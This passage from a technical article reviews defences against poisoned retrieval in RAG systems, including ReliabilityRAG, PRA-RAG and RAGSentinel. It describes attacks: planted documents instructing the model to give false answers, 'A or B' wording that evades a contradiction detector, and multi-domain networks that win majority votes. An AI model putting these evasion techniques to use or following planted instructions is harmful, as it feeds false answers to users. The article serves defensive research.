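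The proof also assumes that the detector's errors are independent, but an attacker can write one text that causes the same error every time. Shen and colleagues tried this with answers of the form "A or B", where A is true and B is false. The detector rarely treats such an answer as contradicting A. With this wording, a false document at the top of the results entered the selected set for 72.4% of questions, up from 61.4%. The errors clearly weren't independent, though accuracy didn't fall, because the main model usually chose A when it read the "A or B" answer beside genuine documents.

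The measured results are still good, though none of them is a guarantee. This table shows the results for GPT-4o mini when it was given ten documents, one of which contained instructions to give a false answer.

| Task and position of the false document | Ordinary RAG | RobustRAG | ReliabilityRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| News questions, no attack | 77 | 71 | 76 |
| News questions, first | 49 | 68 | 70 |
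| News questions, last | 64 | 70 | 76 |
| Biographies, no attack | 81.0 | 61.2 | 80.1 |
| Biographies, first | 65.6 | 60.4 | 77.9 |
| Biographies, last | 9.8 | 61.4 | 79.0 |

Checking every possible set is practical for up to about 20 documents, which means roughly a million sets. For longer lists, ReliabilityRAG draws random samples, choosing documents with more weight more often, and looks for the largest consistent group of samples. If false documents hold a share $\eta$ of the weight, a sample of two is clean with probability $(1-\eta)^2$. With $\eta=0.1$ this is 0.81, and the chance that half or more of 20 samples contain a false document is at most

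$$e^{-2\times20\times(0.81-0.5)^2}\approx 0.021.$$

That suggests about 98% protection, as long as the selection step works whenever most samples are clean. In the main tests with 50 documents, the top-ranked one had about 10% of the weight, so the calculation should roughly apply to a forgery ranked first, but the 61.4% figure comes from that same situation. One reason for the gap is that many genuine search results were irrelevant, and dropping them raised the forgery's share of what remained. A sample with one false and one genuine document can also produce the right answer, and then nothing marks it as suspect.

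Mistral 7B still answered 55% of the questions correctly in that test, compared with 39% for ordinary RAG. When the forgery was in 50th place, it almost never entered the selected set, and accuracy was 72%, compared with 9% for ordinary RAG. The weighting therefore depends on the search engine ranking forgeries low.

### Limits on a shift in meaning

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) bounds how far poisoning can move the combined meaning of the passages. The method turns every subset of a chosen size into a vector, then finds the smallest ball that is centred on one of these vectors and contains more than half of them. It then combines the passages in the subset at the centre, giving more weight to those closest to the question.

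The guarantee requires most subsets to be free of poisoned passages. With $K$ passages, $\varepsilon$ of them poisoned, and subsets of size $n$, the condition is

$$\binom{K-\varepsilon}{n}>\frac12\binom{K}{n}.$$

Requiring most subsets of passages to be clean, meaning that they contain no poisoned passage, is stricter than requiring most passages to be genuine. Ten passages form 45 pairs. If two passages are poisoned, 28 pairs are clean, which is a majority, but if three are poisoned, only 21 are. With subsets of three, even two poisoned passages are too many, because only 56 of the 120 subsets are clean.

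If a ball of radius $R$ around the original centre still contains most subsets after any allowed attack, the centre can move by at most $2R$. Any two majorities of the same collection overlap, so the old and new centres are both within $R$ of a shared point. Finding the exact centre takes too much computation, so Tan and colleagues use an approximation, which raises the limit to $3R$. Distances here are angles, which can't exceed 180 degrees, so the $3R$ limit guarantees nothing when $R$ is 60 degrees or more.

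The bound doesn't guarantee that the verdict stays the same, because a small shift in meaning can reverse it. "The bridge opened in 1931" and "The bridge opened in 1934" have very similar vectors, but a checker has to tell them apart. Tan and colleagues did get good results in practice, with 71% accuracy and a 1% attack success rate on the MS MARCO question set when 20% of the retrieved passages were poisoned.

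It is also unclear how much the theory assumes. Tan and colleagues write that their method needs only a majority of clean subsets and works even if genuine and false passages have very similar vectors. But when they argue that the chosen centre belongs to the clean group, they assume that the two kinds of passage are geometrically separate.

Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) state that assumption explicitly in *RAGSentinel*. Their filter runs a separate open model on the question alone, then on the question with each document in turn, and records how each document changes the model's internal state. It subtracts the average change, discards documents far from the centre of the rest, and passes at most half of the original set (rounded up) to the main model. With $k$ documents, this takes $k+1$ runs of the separate model and one call to the main model, which avoids RobustRAG's repeated calls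 to an expensive model.

Quan and colleagues prove that the filter keeps a majority-sized set with no poisoned documents if fewer than half the documents are poisoned, the genuine ones produce similar changes, and a sufficient gap separates every poisoned document from every genuine one. The last condition assumes most of what a defender would like to know. They argue that a false statement leaves a trace that rewording can't erase, but acknowledge that the theorem doesn't establish this for every false document.

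The condition on genuine documents can fail without any attack. The only passage that dates the Orrin Bridge could easily be the outlier, as it was for GLAD. Quan and colleagues report that RAGSentinel still worked against attackers who knew its design, but those attackers couldn't run the separate model. If an operator uses a popular open model, an attacker might guess which one and test attacks on it.

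### Many pages, one author

All these guarantees require at least an honest majority among the retrieved passages. Choudhary and colleagues point out that no method can guarantee a correct answer when most of the passages are corrupt, unless it has another source of truth. Xiang and colleagues add that the genuine passages must also be useful. If two of ten passages are forged and the other eight are genuine but irrelevant, the majority is honest, but the only two votes are for the forged answer.

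Useful passages can be scarce even for ordinary questions. In the search results that Shen and colleagues used, an average of 19% to 31% of the documents contained the correct answer word for word, depending on the question set. The useful share is probably higher, since a document can give the answer in other words. But if only two or three passages in ten support the right answer, one or two forgeries are enough to remove the guarantee.

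Researchers usually justify a small $m$ by arguing that search engines make it hard to get many pages into the top results. This is reasonable for a famous subject but much less so for a data void. The proofs count passages, but how hard an attack is depends on how many separate publishers the attacker has to control. The Pravda network's many domains could fill several places in the results, and each page would get its own vote.

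The number of poisoned passages would usually be small if each page went wrong independently. Suppose each of ten pages has a 10% chance of being false. If the errors are independent, six or more pages will be false in about one case in 6,800. If all ten pages copy the same original, they will all be false in one case in ten. The expected number of false pages is one either way, but copying makes a false majority nearly 700 times more likely.

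Copying can therefore turn one successful edit into many poisoned passages. If seven websites copy the bridge's date from one Wikipedia article, an attacker who changes the article first gains seven votes with one edit. Shen and colleagues didn't cover this problem in their tests with several forgeries. To make the genuine documents relevant, they replaced the ones that lacked the answer with reworded copies of the ones that contained it. When four of ten documents were false, ReliabilityRAG answered about 52% of news questions correctly and RobustRAG about 26%, but many of the genuine votes came from the same few originals.

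A checker could give one vote to each independent origin instead of each page. The $2m$ rule would still hold, with $m$ now the number of origins an attacker controls. If the seven pages in a 7–3 vote came from two publishers and the other three were independent, the result would become 2–3. It is hard to find out who owns a page and where its facts came from, since a website that copies a date from Wikipedia may not cite it.

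### An unchanged answer can still be false

The vote guarantees only that the attacker hasn't changed the result. If seven pages honestly repeat a wrong date and three give the right one, the wrong date wins 7–3 and is certified against one replaced page. The same guarantee means that correcting a single page can't change the verdict either.

RobustRAG's published figures measure both stability and correctness, because the researchers had the correct answers and counted only questions that the system got right. An operator checking a new claim doesn't know the correct answer, so they can establish only that the verdict is stable. Reading the passages separately doesn't remove the model's own errors. If the model misunderstands a technical term, it may do so in all ten readings and produce a unanimous wrong verdict.

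A true answer can also fail to be certified. If one archive page gives the bridge's opening date and nine others don't mention it, the vote is 1–0, and replacing a single page could change the result. A checker that published only certified verdicts would have to answer "not enough information", however reliable the archive was.
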